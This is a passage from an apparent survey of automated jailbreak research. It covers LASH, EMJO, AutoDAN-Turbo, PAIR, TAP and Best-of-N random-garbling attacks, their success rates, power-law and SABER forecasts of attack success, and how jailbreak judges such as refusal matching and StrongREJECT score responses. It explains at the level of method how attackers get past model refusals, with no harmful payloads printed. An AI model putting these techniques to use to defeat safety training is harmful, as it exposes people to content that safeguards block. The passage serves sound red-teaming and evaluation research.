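### Reusing and combining attacks in 2025 and 2026

Several recent systems learn from past attacks. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025) report in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* that their JailExpert system raised success rates by an average of 24% over the best earlier text-only attack and was 2.7 times as efficient.

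In *Experience-Driven Multi-Agent Optimization for Black-Box Jailbreak Attacks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe EMJO, a system that divides the work between an attacker, an analyser and a judge. It stores successful prompts and reusable patterns and carries them over from one task to the next. In tests on a range of target models and two sets of requests, EMJO improved the success rate by up to 11 percentage points over earlier text-only attacks and used up to 7.9 times fewer queries. These two maximum figures may not come from the same target or comparison.

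LASH combines the outputs of other attacks. Nafi, Suya and colleagues (2026), in *LASH*, start by running PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo on a request with small budgets of 5, 5 and 10 queries. Each attack contributes a seed prompt, and a composition model blends some or all of the seeds into one new prompt. Each seed i has a weight that tells the composition model how much influence to give it:

wᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₖ))

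The z values can be any numbers, and the formula turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. If three seeds have z values of 1, 0 and −1, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A genetic algorithm then searches for better z values without directly editing the text of a prompt. It scores any response containing a refusal phrase as zero, and GPT-4o-mini scores the others from 0 to 10.

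Nafi and colleagues tested LASH on JailbreakBench's 100 requests, using at most 160 queries to the target model per request. The success rates below count a response only if it contains no refusal phrase and GPT-4o-mini gives it a high score.

| Target model | LASH | Best text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80% | 31% (TAP) |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 68% (TAP) |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 49% (PAIR) |
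| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 81% (FlipAttack) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 62% (AutoDAN-Turbo) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 31% | 24% (TAP) |

LASH averaged a 74.5% success rate and 30 target queries per request. Its reported margin over TAP, the baseline with the best average, is 33.8 points. An attacker who chose the best text-only baseline for each target would average 52.5%, which reduces the margin to 22 points. When success is judged by refusal matching alone, LASH averaged 84.5%, which is 17.7 points more than FlipAttack, a method that transforms the request by a fixed rule and involves no search.

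Some of the baselines look weak. TAP succeeded on 68% of requests against Llama-3-8B but only 17% against Vicuna-7B, although Vicuna is usually one of the easiest models to jailbreak. In Mehrotra and colleagues' tests, TAP reached 98% on the larger Vicuna-13B. LASH's lead on Vicuna may therefore come as much from how TAP ran in this experiment as from combining attacks.

### How much of this is discovery

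AutoDAN-Turbo has the strongest claim to discovering strategies itself. Liu and colleagues gave it no list of strategies, and it produced libraries of 56 and 73 strategies with two different attacker models. PAIR begins with three approaches and Rainbow Teaming with ten attack styles, each with handwritten examples. Rainbow Teaming can fill cells that no human-written prompt covers, but only cells that people have defined.

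The number of strategies in the library is weak evidence that they are new. The summariser model's output determines what counts as a separate strategy, and it only has to avoid duplicating the library, not the published literature. The example that Liu and colleagues feature on the first page combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users. Both are familiar forms of persuasion, and appeals to authority were already among PAIR's instructions, so this strategy is better described as a new combination than as a new kind of approach. Such techniques may also have appeared in the attacker model's training data.

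In another experiment, the system stopped finding new strategies while useful published ones were still missing from its library. Liu and colleagues ran it until 3,000 iterations had produced no new strategies, then added seven from published papers, including some based on ciphers and pictures made of text characters. The library grew by between 12 and 14 strategies. With Llama-3-70B as the attacker, the success rate rose from 34.3% to 39.4% on Llama-2-7B and from 88.5% to 93.4% on GPT-4 Turbo.

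With Gemma-7B as the attacker, the gain on GPT-4 Turbo is doubtful. The experiment shows a rise from 73.8% to 81.9%, but the paper's main results give 83.8% for the version without human strategies.

LASH is designed to combine attacks, and its seeds carry over whatever human guidance went into the three original ones. On Llama-2-7B, at least one seed worked on 49% of requests, while LASH succeeded on 80%. This comparison doesn't show whether blending the seeds works better than trying them separately, because the seeds had used at most 20 queries per request and LASH could use up to 140 more. A fairer comparison would use those extra queries for new rewrites of individual seeds.

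On GPT-4o-mini, LASH succeeded on 85% of requests with optimised weights and 24% with equal weights. This suggests that the weights matter, but optimising them also means trying many more prompts, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

EMJO's reported gains show that a bank of past successes can make attacks more efficient and more effective. The bank may not contain a new approach, though, because storing good wordings could produce the same gains. People could test this directly by comparing each stored pattern with a catalogue of known strategies.

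### When one judge both guides and grades

An attack that stops at the first response its judge accepts will also stop if the judge accepts a response by mistake. If the same judge then grades the attack, that mistake counts as a success.

PAIR used Llama Guard for both jobs. In a check against human labels, Llama Guard wrongly accepted 7% of the responses that were not jailbreaks. This error rate does not apply equally to every response. If it did, 90 independent attempts would almost guarantee a false success, but Llama Guard accepted none of Claude 2.1's responses, even though PAIR could make 9,000 attempts against that model. Llama Guard evidently classifies plain refusals well, so its mistakes are more likely when a model gives a partial or evasive answer.

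In Mehrotra and colleagues' comparison of TAP and PAIR, GPT-4 did both jobs, with a false positive rate of 13%. Judged by GPT-4, TAP led PAIR by 40 points on GPT-4 Turbo. When the researchers labelled the responses by hand, without knowing which attack had produced them, the lead was 18 points, so using the same judge for both attacks had not made the margin accurate.

In their main experiments, Samvelyan and colleagues mostly kept guiding the search separate from grading the results. They used Llama-2-70B to choose which prompts stayed in the archive and GPT-4 to grade the results, though Llama Guard, their other grader, also influenced which cells the program worked on. In a further cybersecurity experiment, they appear to have used the same automatic judging method for both guiding and grading. That method gave the archived prompts a 100% success rate on all four targets, while human experts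 put the rate between 80% and 94%.

AutoDAN-Turbo most clearly separates the scorer that guides the search from the graders that measure success. Gemma-7B scored responses during the search, while HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT, which also rates answer quality, graded the final results. AutoDAN-Turbo led the other attacks under both graders, although its average StrongREJECT score was only 0.25 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for Rainbow Teaming.

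LASH, by contrast, uses GPT-4o-mini to write the combined prompts, guide the search and grade the result, and GPT-4o-mini is also one of the six targets. Nafi and colleagues ran each baseline with the standard settings from its original paper, so the baselines were probably optimizing against other judges. If so, only LASH optimized its prompts against the judge used in the final test.

The results on Llama 2 are consistent with this. With their full budgets, PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 1%, 31% and 7% of requests, so together they covered at most 39%. Yet the seeds from much shorter runs of the same three attacks covered 49%. The full attacks may have scored lower because they often stopped at a response that satisfied their own judge but not GPT-4o-mini. Rescoring all the responses with an independent judge would show how much of LASH's margin remains.

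*RedEvoAgent* (2026) partly guards against this kind of overfitting by keeping a revised attack method only if it scores better on a separate set of validation requests. This prevents the system from adopting a change that helps on only a few requests, but a change that exploits a weakness in the judge could still pass.

### The calls that query counts leave out

The query counts for PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and LASH include only calls to the target model. This is the right measure for an attacker who doesn't want the target's provider to notice, but it understates the resources the attack uses. *ECHO* (2026) points out that methods like PAIR and TAP also call the attacker model at every refinement.

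Each PAIR attempt takes one call each to the attacker, target and judge, so PAIR's average of 47 target queries on GPT-4 Turbo means about 141 calls in total. TAP adds a call to check whether the prompt is on topic, and it also uses calls to write and check prompts that it then discards. If TAP discarded half of its prompts, its average of 22.5 target queries on the same model would mean about 135 calls. It would then have halved the target queries while barely reducing the total calls. Mehrotra and colleagues put TAP's cost at under $3 per request on the commercial models.

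AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 6.7 target queries per success, compared with about 52 for PAIR and TAP. That average excludes failed attacks and the queries used to build the library. The main learning stage went through 400 requests five times, with up to 150 attempts per request each time, so it could use as many as 300,000 target queries. Liu and colleagues gave the baselines the same total number of iterations in the main comparison. The low count is an advantage for someone who already has the library, as it is with GPTFuzzer's reusable templates.

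LASH's average of 30 queries includes the target queries used to produce the seeds, but not the calls to GPT-4o-mini for composing and scoring prompts. If AutoDAN-Turbo supplies its seed from an existing library, the average also omits the model calls used to build that library.

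## Best-of-N: random character changes repeated many times

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that randomly garbles the spelling of a request, sends it to the target model, and tries a new garbling if the attempt fails. Unlike PAIR and TAP, the method needs no attacker model, only a judge. It needs only text access to the target and does not use failed attempts to choose later ones, so the 500th prompt is no better on average than the first.

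### The attack

Every attempt starts from the original request and makes three kinds of random change:

- It shuffles the letters inside many of the longer words, leaving the first and last letters in place.
- It switches many letters between upper and lower case.
- It replaces a few characters with their neighbours in the standard computer character set.

With the first two changes, the harmless question "Please describe the weather in Lisbon" might become "PaELse DseRcBie tHe wTAehEr iN LsBIon". Hughes and colleagues limited the changes so that people could still read the result. Replacement is the rarest change because it makes the text hardest to read.

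GPT-4o grades each response using instructions from HarmBench. The program stops at the first response GPT-4o grades as a success, or after N attempts. A few extra rules catch common grading mistakes. For example, a response can't count as a success if it is very short or mostly repeats the request.

### Results on the models of 2024

The main experiment used the 159 standard requests in HarmBench's test set and allowed up to 10,000 attempts on each, at temperature 1. Hughes and colleagues then read every response that GPT-4o had accepted. They counted a response as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete. This criterion is lenient, although they report that most successes were comprehensive.

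| Target model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

When each request was sent once, unchanged, one of 159 (0.6%) worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none worked against Gemini 1.5 Pro.

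The human check makes the figures in the last column more trustworthy than most in this literature. If anything, they are too low, because when a GPT-4o error ended the search early, the reviewers marked the request as a failure, though more attempts might have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues think this explains why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off at high N.

The figures for 100 and 1,000 attempts are less certain. Hughes and colleagues ran the attack once per request and simulated further runs by shuffling the order of the recorded attempts. Each successful record ends with its first success, so shuffling can move the success earlier but never later. If a request first succeeded on attempt 1,000, for example, shuffling has a 10% chance of moving that success into the first 100. If the procedure worked as described, these figures are somewhat too high.

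Hughes and colleagues estimated that the 100-attempt version of the attack cost about $9 to run on GPT-4o, including the judge. On the cheapest target models, the judge accounted for 95% of the cost.

Best-of-N also worked against circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. It succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama 3 model with this defence, compared with 94% for the ordinary version. In replies to a forum post about the work, titled *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, one of the researchers reported a 69.2% success rate after 3,000 attempts on o1-mini, an early reasoning model. Newer models have since replaced all these targets, but the figures show that safety training in 2024 could make a model very likely to refuse on one attempt and still fail against thousands.

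Best-of-N also combines well with other attacks. Hughes and colleagues placed a long series of invented exchanges, in which the model appears to answer harmful requests, before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests. Best-of-N alone reached 74% after 6,000 attempts, but with the prefix it reached the same rate after 218. The 218 attempts don't include the work of making the prefix, which used responses that Best-of-N had obtained.

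### Do the character changes matter?

Since repetition alone can produce successes, Hughes and colleagues also sent each unchanged request 500 times at temperature 1 as a control.

| Target model | Best-of-N, 500 attempts | Unchanged request, 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | About 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | About 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23% | About 7% |

The last column is calculated from the ratios between the two methods that Hughes and colleagues report. Their text seems to have swapped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the table matches figures to models using their cost analysis, which lists each model's rate at 500 attempts.

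Resampling therefore explains part of the success on GPT-4o and very little on Claude. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the changes work by adding variety to the model's outputs, but variety alone can't be the whole explanation. Each attempt uses a fresh variant, so the chance of success per attempt is the average over all possible variants. Ten variants that each work 1% of the time are as useful as one that works 10% of the time and nine that never work. For Best-of-N to beat resampling, the garbled versions must succeed more often on average than the original wording.

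The effect of the changes is easier to see at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from the model's answers. At that setting, resampling the unchanged request had almost no success except on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Best-of-N still worked. Its success rate after 10,000 attempts was only 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1 on Claude 3 Opus, though it was 27.7 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Random changes to the prompt can therefore provide much of the variation in answers that random sampling produces at higher temperatures.

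The control does not show whether garbled text weakens refusals in general or whether a few lucky garblings account for most of the successful jailbreaks. Sending one fixed garbling 500 times would help separate these explanations, but the experiment did not do this.

### Successful prompts often fail the second time

Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt another 100 times. At temperature 1, the text prompts produced a harmful response only about 30% of the time on average, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, the average across the six models was slightly higher, at about 33%, and most prompts worked either nearly every time or hardly ever.

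"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" concludes that the method exploits randomness and does not discover reliable jailbreaks. Models shown lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts could not describe any difference between them. A garbled prompt that works for one request is also of little use for any other, whereas a GPTFuzzer template can be reused.

Still, 30% is a high rate for a prompt that the program found by chance. Suppose the variants of a request work 1% of the time on average. If they were all equally good, a prompt that had succeeded once would work again only 1% of the time. But if one variant in 30 works 30% of the time and the others never do, the average is still 1%, and every successful prompt will work again 30% of the time. The reliability test therefore suggests that a minority of variants are much better than the rest. The program has to find one of them and then also be lucky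 with the model's response.

This inference is safest for hard requests. An easy request may have a 30% chance of success with almost any garbling, and the reported averages mix easy and hard requests.

Requests differ greatly in difficulty, and those that are hard to jailbreak on one model tend to be hard on others. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each had needed, and the rankings for different models usually correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. The correlations were only 0.3 to 0.5 for the model with circuit breakers, so this defence seems to protect against a different set of requests.

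### Why averaging bends the curve

The differences in difficulty also determine how the success rate grows with N. For a single request with a fixed chance p of success per attempt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with N. The failure rate across a test set doesn't follow this pattern when the requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half the requests have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.001. The last column shows a set with the same average p in which every request is equally hard.

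| Attempts | Easy half | Hard half | Whole set | Equally hard requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

After 100 attempts, the attack has already succeeded on almost all of the easy half, so almost all further progress comes from the hard half. The average p at the start is a poor predictor of this later stage. With only two groups, the success rate rises quickly, slows down and then rises again. When difficulty is spread over many levels, these steps merge into one long, slow rise.

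Hughes and colleagues found that the climb roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ C × N^(−a)

C and a are constants for a given model and attack. When the success rate is near 100%, the left side nearly equals the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in N multiplies the left side by the same factor, which is about one half when a = 0.3 and one tenth when a = 1.

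Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when exponential curves for single requests add up to a power law. After N attempts, most requests whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/N have succeeded, and most with p well below 1/N have not. The share of requests still failing is therefore close to the share with p below about 1/N. If the share with p below a small value x shrinks in proportion to x^a, the share of failures shrinks in proportion to N^(−a).

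Schaeffer and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that a power law with exponent a appears for large N if and only if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(a−1), so the easy requests don't affect the exponent.

Their account also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the Best-of-N data, with a success rate that rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request had succeeded within the budget, so the test set had no long tail of very hard requests to slow the average down.

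A predictable curve would let a developer estimate the result of a large attack from a small one. Hughes and colleagues fitted the power law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates, partly because the simulated runs gave requests that had not yet succeeded no chance of success. Giving these requests a small chance cut the error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.3 points to 0.9, but made the forecasts for the Gemini models too high.

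### SABER: forecasting from 100 attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, begin with the distribution of difficulty and derive the curve from it. Their method, SABER, assumes that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1:

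density at p ∝ p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(c−1)

The parameter a controls how many requests have a per-attempt success probability near zero. When a is below 1, the density is highest near zero, as Schaeffer and colleagues' result requires, so for large N the share of failures is proportional to N^(−a).

The method has three steps:

1. Make n attempts on every request and count the successes for each.
2. Find the values of a and c that make these counts most likely.
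3. Start from the measured success rate at n and extend it to N.

If the share of failures is K × N^(−a) for some constant K, then dividing the share at N by the share at n removes K. This leaves

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a

Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests after 100 attempts, and the exponent a is 0.3. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the 40% that failed by (100/1,000)^0.3, or about 0.5, which leaves about 20% failing and a forecast success rate of 80%. At 10,000 attempts, the forecast would be 90%. A smaller a means slower progress. One passage in the paper states the opposite, but the formula is clear.

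Step 2 matters because of the requests with no successes. A request that has failed 100 times might have p = 0.005 or p = 0.00001, but a naive forecast sets p to zero, which implies the request will never succeed. SABER uses the pattern across all requests to estimate how many of these apparent zeros are really small positive values.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges, using the same 159 HarmBench requests as Hughes and colleagues. They collected 10,000 responses per request and used a sample of 100 of them to forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts. SABER's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the naive forecast. The paper's introduction gives SABER's average error as 1.25 points, but the 12 errors in the results table average 1.66, which matches the abstract.

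The average hides a weaker result for character changes, the attack that matters most here:

| Target model | Judge | Forecast at 1,000 | Measured at 1,000 | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 89.4% | 92.6% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 82.5% | 88.6% | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench classifier | 96.4% | 97.6% | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.9% | 88.0% | 0.9 |

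These four errors average 2.8 points, which is still useful accuracy for a forecast based on a tenth of the attempts. Some of the other attacks were easy to forecast. In three of the 12 combinations, nearly all the requests had succeeded early, so even the naive forecast came within 2.5 points.

The exponent can also matter more than the success rate on the first attempt. Feng and colleagues compared character changes with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, on GPT-4.1-mini. Under the HarmBench classifier, the fitted distributions imply that a single attempt succeeds about 15% of the time with character changes and 27% with ADV-LLM. But the exponent a was 0.37 for character changes and only 0.16 for ADV-LLM. Character changes had overtaken ADV-LLM by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

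The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption that passed statistical tests in nine of the 12 combinations. It gives every request some chance of success, so the forecast always approaches 100% as N grows. If a share π of the requests could never succeed, the true limit would be 1 − π. Feng and colleagues provide a version of the formula for this case, but 100 attempts are too few to establish π. A request with p = 0.0001 will fail all 100 attempts 99% of the time, and then it can't be distinguished from an impossible one.

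Feng and colleagues acknowledge that SABER's forecasts tend to be too low, and they leave the cause to future work. In the main test, nine of the 12 forecasts were below the measured rate and two were above it.

### Biroli's case against the power law

One possible cause is that the curve is not a power law. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent increases with the number of attempts. A line fitted to the first hundred attempts would then predict too few successes later.

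His model borrows from the physics of particles escaping over energy barriers. A response is harmful with probability

p = e^(−(A + H/T))

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. A is a barrier that belongs to the request, H is an extra barrier that depends on the variant, and T is the sampling temperature. At temperature 1, a request with A = 2 and a variant with H = 1 give p = e^(−3), or about 5%. A worse variant with H = 5 gives e^(−7), or about 0.1%.

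A follows a normal distribution across requests. H follows an exponential distribution across the variants of one request, so low barriers are more common than high ones. Its rate differs between requests, and the logarithm of the rate is also normally distributed. Five numbers therefore describe a model under a given attack: the mean and spread of A, the mean and spread of the log rate, and the correlation between A and the log rate.

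If the attacker draws one response per variant, only the average success probability p over variants matters. Each request then has an overall barrier, E = −log(average p), which also roughly follows a bell curve. The requests left after N attempts are mostly those with E above log N. With each equal increase in log N, the share of requests above it shrinks by a growing factor on a bell curve, but by a constant factor under a Beta distribution. The two models' predictions can therefore be similar over a short range of N but differ for the very hard requests.

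To test this, Biroli attacked two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 400 AdvBench requests. He fitted the statistical model to 100 variants of each request, with 300 responses per variant. He then ran a separate attack with 10,000 variants and one response to each. The table shows the exponent at different points on the curve for the 7-billion-parameter model. Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier are automatic judges.

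| Attempts | Measured, Granite Guardian | Measured, HarmBench classifier | Biroli's forecast for the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

With ten times as many attempts, 58% of the failures would remain at an exponent of 0.24, but only 22% at 0.65. The formula of Hughes and colleagues allows some drift in the exponent, because −log(ASR) differs from the share of failures when the success rate is low. But when fitted to the first 100 attempts, their formula gives exponents between 0.13 and 0.28, far less than the measured rise.

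Biroli also compared forecasts beyond 100 attempts on both models, using labels from each judge and from the two combined. His forecasts of the share of failures were wrong by an average factor of 1.04 to 1.23. Forecasts from the Beta distribution that SABER uses were wrong by a factor of 1.25 to 1.94. Such factors can correspond to small differences in success rate. If the attack actually fails on 2% of requests, a forecast of 4% is wrong by a factor of two, but the predicted success rate is 96% instead of 98%.

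His forecast also used much more data than SABER requires. With 100 variants and 300 responses to each, he collected 30,000 responses per request to predict the result of 10,000 attempts. The experiment is a good test of the curve's shape, but it doesn't offer a way to measure risk with fewer responses.

Another 2026 study, by Halder and colleagues, had reported that the power law changes to exponential growth at large N. Biroli attributes this to the test set's finite size. Once every request except the hardest has almost certainly succeeded, the curve follows that one request, whose chance of failure falls exponentially. This does not explain the figures in the table, because no single request made up more than half of the remaining failures until after 5,000 attempts.

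The model also fits the finding that some variants are much better than others. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Biroli could partly predict a variant's success rate from the model's internal state before it wrote anything. He then adjusted the random changes to move that internal state in the direction linked to success. On a small set of requests, a modest shift raised the rate of responses judged harmful from 5.6% to 16.4%, and the opposite shift lowered it to 2.2%. Similar or larger shifts in a random direction made almost no difference. This is more direct evidence that the choice of variant matters than the reliability test provides.

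### How far the challenge reaches

Most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to the embeddings (the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input tokens) instead of changing characters. Only someone running the model can do this, so this attack differs from the one Hughes and colleagues used on commercial services. Biroli tested character changes only on the 3-billion-parameter model, with 100 requests and up to 100 variants of each. His five-number model fitted those results well, but they don't cover the disputed range, which is beyond the first 100 attempts.

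All five models in the study were open and had 3 to 9 billion parameters, and only the two Qwen models went through the long attack. The requests came from AdvBench, where Golchin and Wetter found many near-duplicates, so the 400 requests may cover fewer than 400 levels of difficulty.

The main judge, Granite Guardian, was also inaccurate. Biroli labelled 500 responses by hand and estimated that only 14% of the responses it flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. The errors were worst on the 20 hardest requests, where only 2 of 97 responses flagged by Granite Guardian alone were harmful. Its curve at large N therefore partly measures how often the judge wrongly flags responses. The results with the stricter labels deserve more weight, and they show the same upward drift.

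For the original attack on commercial models, the evidence against a fixed exponent is indirect. Hughes and colleagues noticed that the curve for GPT-4o bent slightly towards higher success than the power law predicted, and SABER's forecasts for character changes on GPT-4.1-mini were too low under both judges. A rising exponent would produce both results, though neither rules out other causes. The power law remains a reasonable approximation for a tenfold forecast, but over longer ranges it may well underestimate the attacker's success rate.

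Requests that can never succeed would cause the opposite error, because Biroli's model, like SABER's standard formula, assumes that every request eventually succeeds. When both judges had to agree that an attempt had succeeded, 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded in 10,000 attempts against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

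## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

In the paper that introduced GCG, Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the request. They noted that a person might have to judge this, and they printed no list of refusal phrases. Later papers still credit them with refusal matching, probably because of the code they released. Refusal matching counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from such a list.

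*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes a version of the rule that checks only how a response begins, while Nguyen and colleagues search the whole response.

Refusal matching is popular because it is fast and repeatable. When Yu and colleagues compared judges for GPTFuzzer, refusal matching processed 1,540 responses in under a second, while GPT-4 took 87 minutes. Its verdict on a given response also stays the same every time, whereas a judge that runs on a company's hosted model may give different verdicts whenever the company updates the model.

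### The two errors of refusal matching

The rule counts any text without a listed phrase as a success, including evasive replies, nonsense and answers to a different question. The incomplete and unrealistic answers that Zhu and colleagues found after GCG attacks would often pass. The rule also rejects any text that contains a listed phrase, even a full harmful answer with the phrase in an attached disclaimer.

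The comparison by Yu and colleagues shows how common the second error can be. They labelled GPT-3.5's responses to 20 harmful questions, each asked with all 77 of their hand-written templates, and counted a harmful answer with a warning as a success. The table gives each judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real successes it accepted, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of failures it accepted.

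| Judge | TPR | FPR | Time for 1,540 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 34.3% | 8.8% | Under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 minutes |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 92.5% | 8.2% | 87 minutes |
| GPTFuzzer's RoBERTa classifier | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 seconds |

Refusal matching missed about two-thirds of the successes. It misses a success only when the response contains a listed phrase, so most of the harmful answers in this set must have contained one. These phrases probably came from disclaimers, although Yu and colleagues mention only the rule's strictness and the variety of possible responses.

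The accuracy figures in the same comparison imply that about 35% of the responses were real successes. Refusal matching would have reported about 18%, roughly half the true rate. RoBERTa led partly because Yu and colleagues had trained it on responses to the same 77 templates, so only the questions were new to it in the test.

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found a bias in the other direction. They had five people rate 1,361 responses from 1 (least jailbroken) to 5 (fully jailbroken), then converted the median rating to a scale from 0 to 1. The responses came from 17 jailbreak methods, including translations and odd encodings, and from four models, one without safety training.

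On this set, refusal matching scored the responses 0.48 higher on average than people did. The reported errors imply that it counted about 65% of the responses that people had rated completely harmless as successful attacks. Its ranking of the jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39).

The two results are compatible. Refusal matching understates success when models attach disclaimers to harmful answers, and overstates it when failed attacks produce rambling or garbled text instead of a plain refusal. A researcher can't tell which error dominates without reading a sample of the responses.

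### Judges that assess the content

Moderation filters check whether a text contains harmful content, not whether it answers the request. A harmful answer may contain no alarming words. Yu and colleagues give the example of a reply that recommends gathering a skilled team and planning carefully, which is harmless on its own but answers the request if the question was about committing a crime.

The HarmBench classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned to classify whether a response is an example of a given harmful behaviour. Its input is the response and a description of the behaviour.

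Other judges are general-purpose models with written instructions. JailbreakBench's judge gives a single yes or no. The judge from JailbreakRadar, another benchmark, also gives one verdict, but it counts an attack as successful only if the response adds something to the prompt, provides or shows willingness to provide some of the requested information, and stays relevant to the question.

StrongREJECT, the judge designed by Souly and colleagues, splits the decision into three questions. A model decides whether the response refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1,

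score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. A response with the lowest rating on both gets zero, the same as a refusal.

The instructions address both errors of refusal matching. They tell the judge to ignore disclaimers, except in creative writing, and to treat a response with no relevant content as a refusal. StrongREJECT has two versions. One gives these instructions to a model such as GPT-4o-mini, and the other is a small model, Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on about 15,000 responses scored by the first.

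Souly and colleagues compared both versions with seven other judges. In the table, bias is the average difference between the judge's score and the human score, and error is the average size of that difference, ignoring its sign. The last column shows how well the judge's ranking of jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 matched the human ranking.

| Judge | Bias | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
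| Refusal matching | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| A GPT-4 harmfulness rating | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's rating instructions | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, written instructions | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The moderation filter's overall error seems acceptable only because the filter rarely flags anything and people had rated about three-quarters of the responses as completely harmless. On the rest, its error was 0.76, the highest of any judge. The HarmBench classifier and PAIR's instructions had similar errors on those responses (0.24 and 0.22), so the classifier's large overall lead comes from recognising harmless responses.

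Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to measure how useful a response is to an attacker, and they compared it with other judges by that standard. Some of those judges were designed to measure other things, such as whether a response breaches a policy at all, so part of their apparent error comes from a different definition of success.

Souly and colleagues used StrongREJECT to test 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-70B with 313 requests. About 70% of the requests were new, and the rest came from earlier work. They chose requests with checkable answers because some existing sets include questions that no response could properly answer. Most jailbreaks scored far below the success rates in their original papers. For example, an earlier paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time against GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce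 this, the responses were mostly empty or incoherent.

The most effective methods were PAIR and PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts), which both use an attacker model. Picking the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request gave average scores between 0.95 and 0.99. This suggests that the models remained vulnerable, although picking the highest of many scores also favors responses that the judge mistakenly scored too high.

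JADES, a judge from 2025, divides the request into weighted sub-questions, as Mu describes it, then finds the sentences in the response that bear on each one and scores them on a five-level scale. The total is the weighted average of these scores. For example, if three sub-questions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the response scores 1, 0.5 and 0 on them, the total is 0.65. JADES treats totals between 0.25 and 0.75 as partial success, which includes this response.

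### Six judges on the same responses

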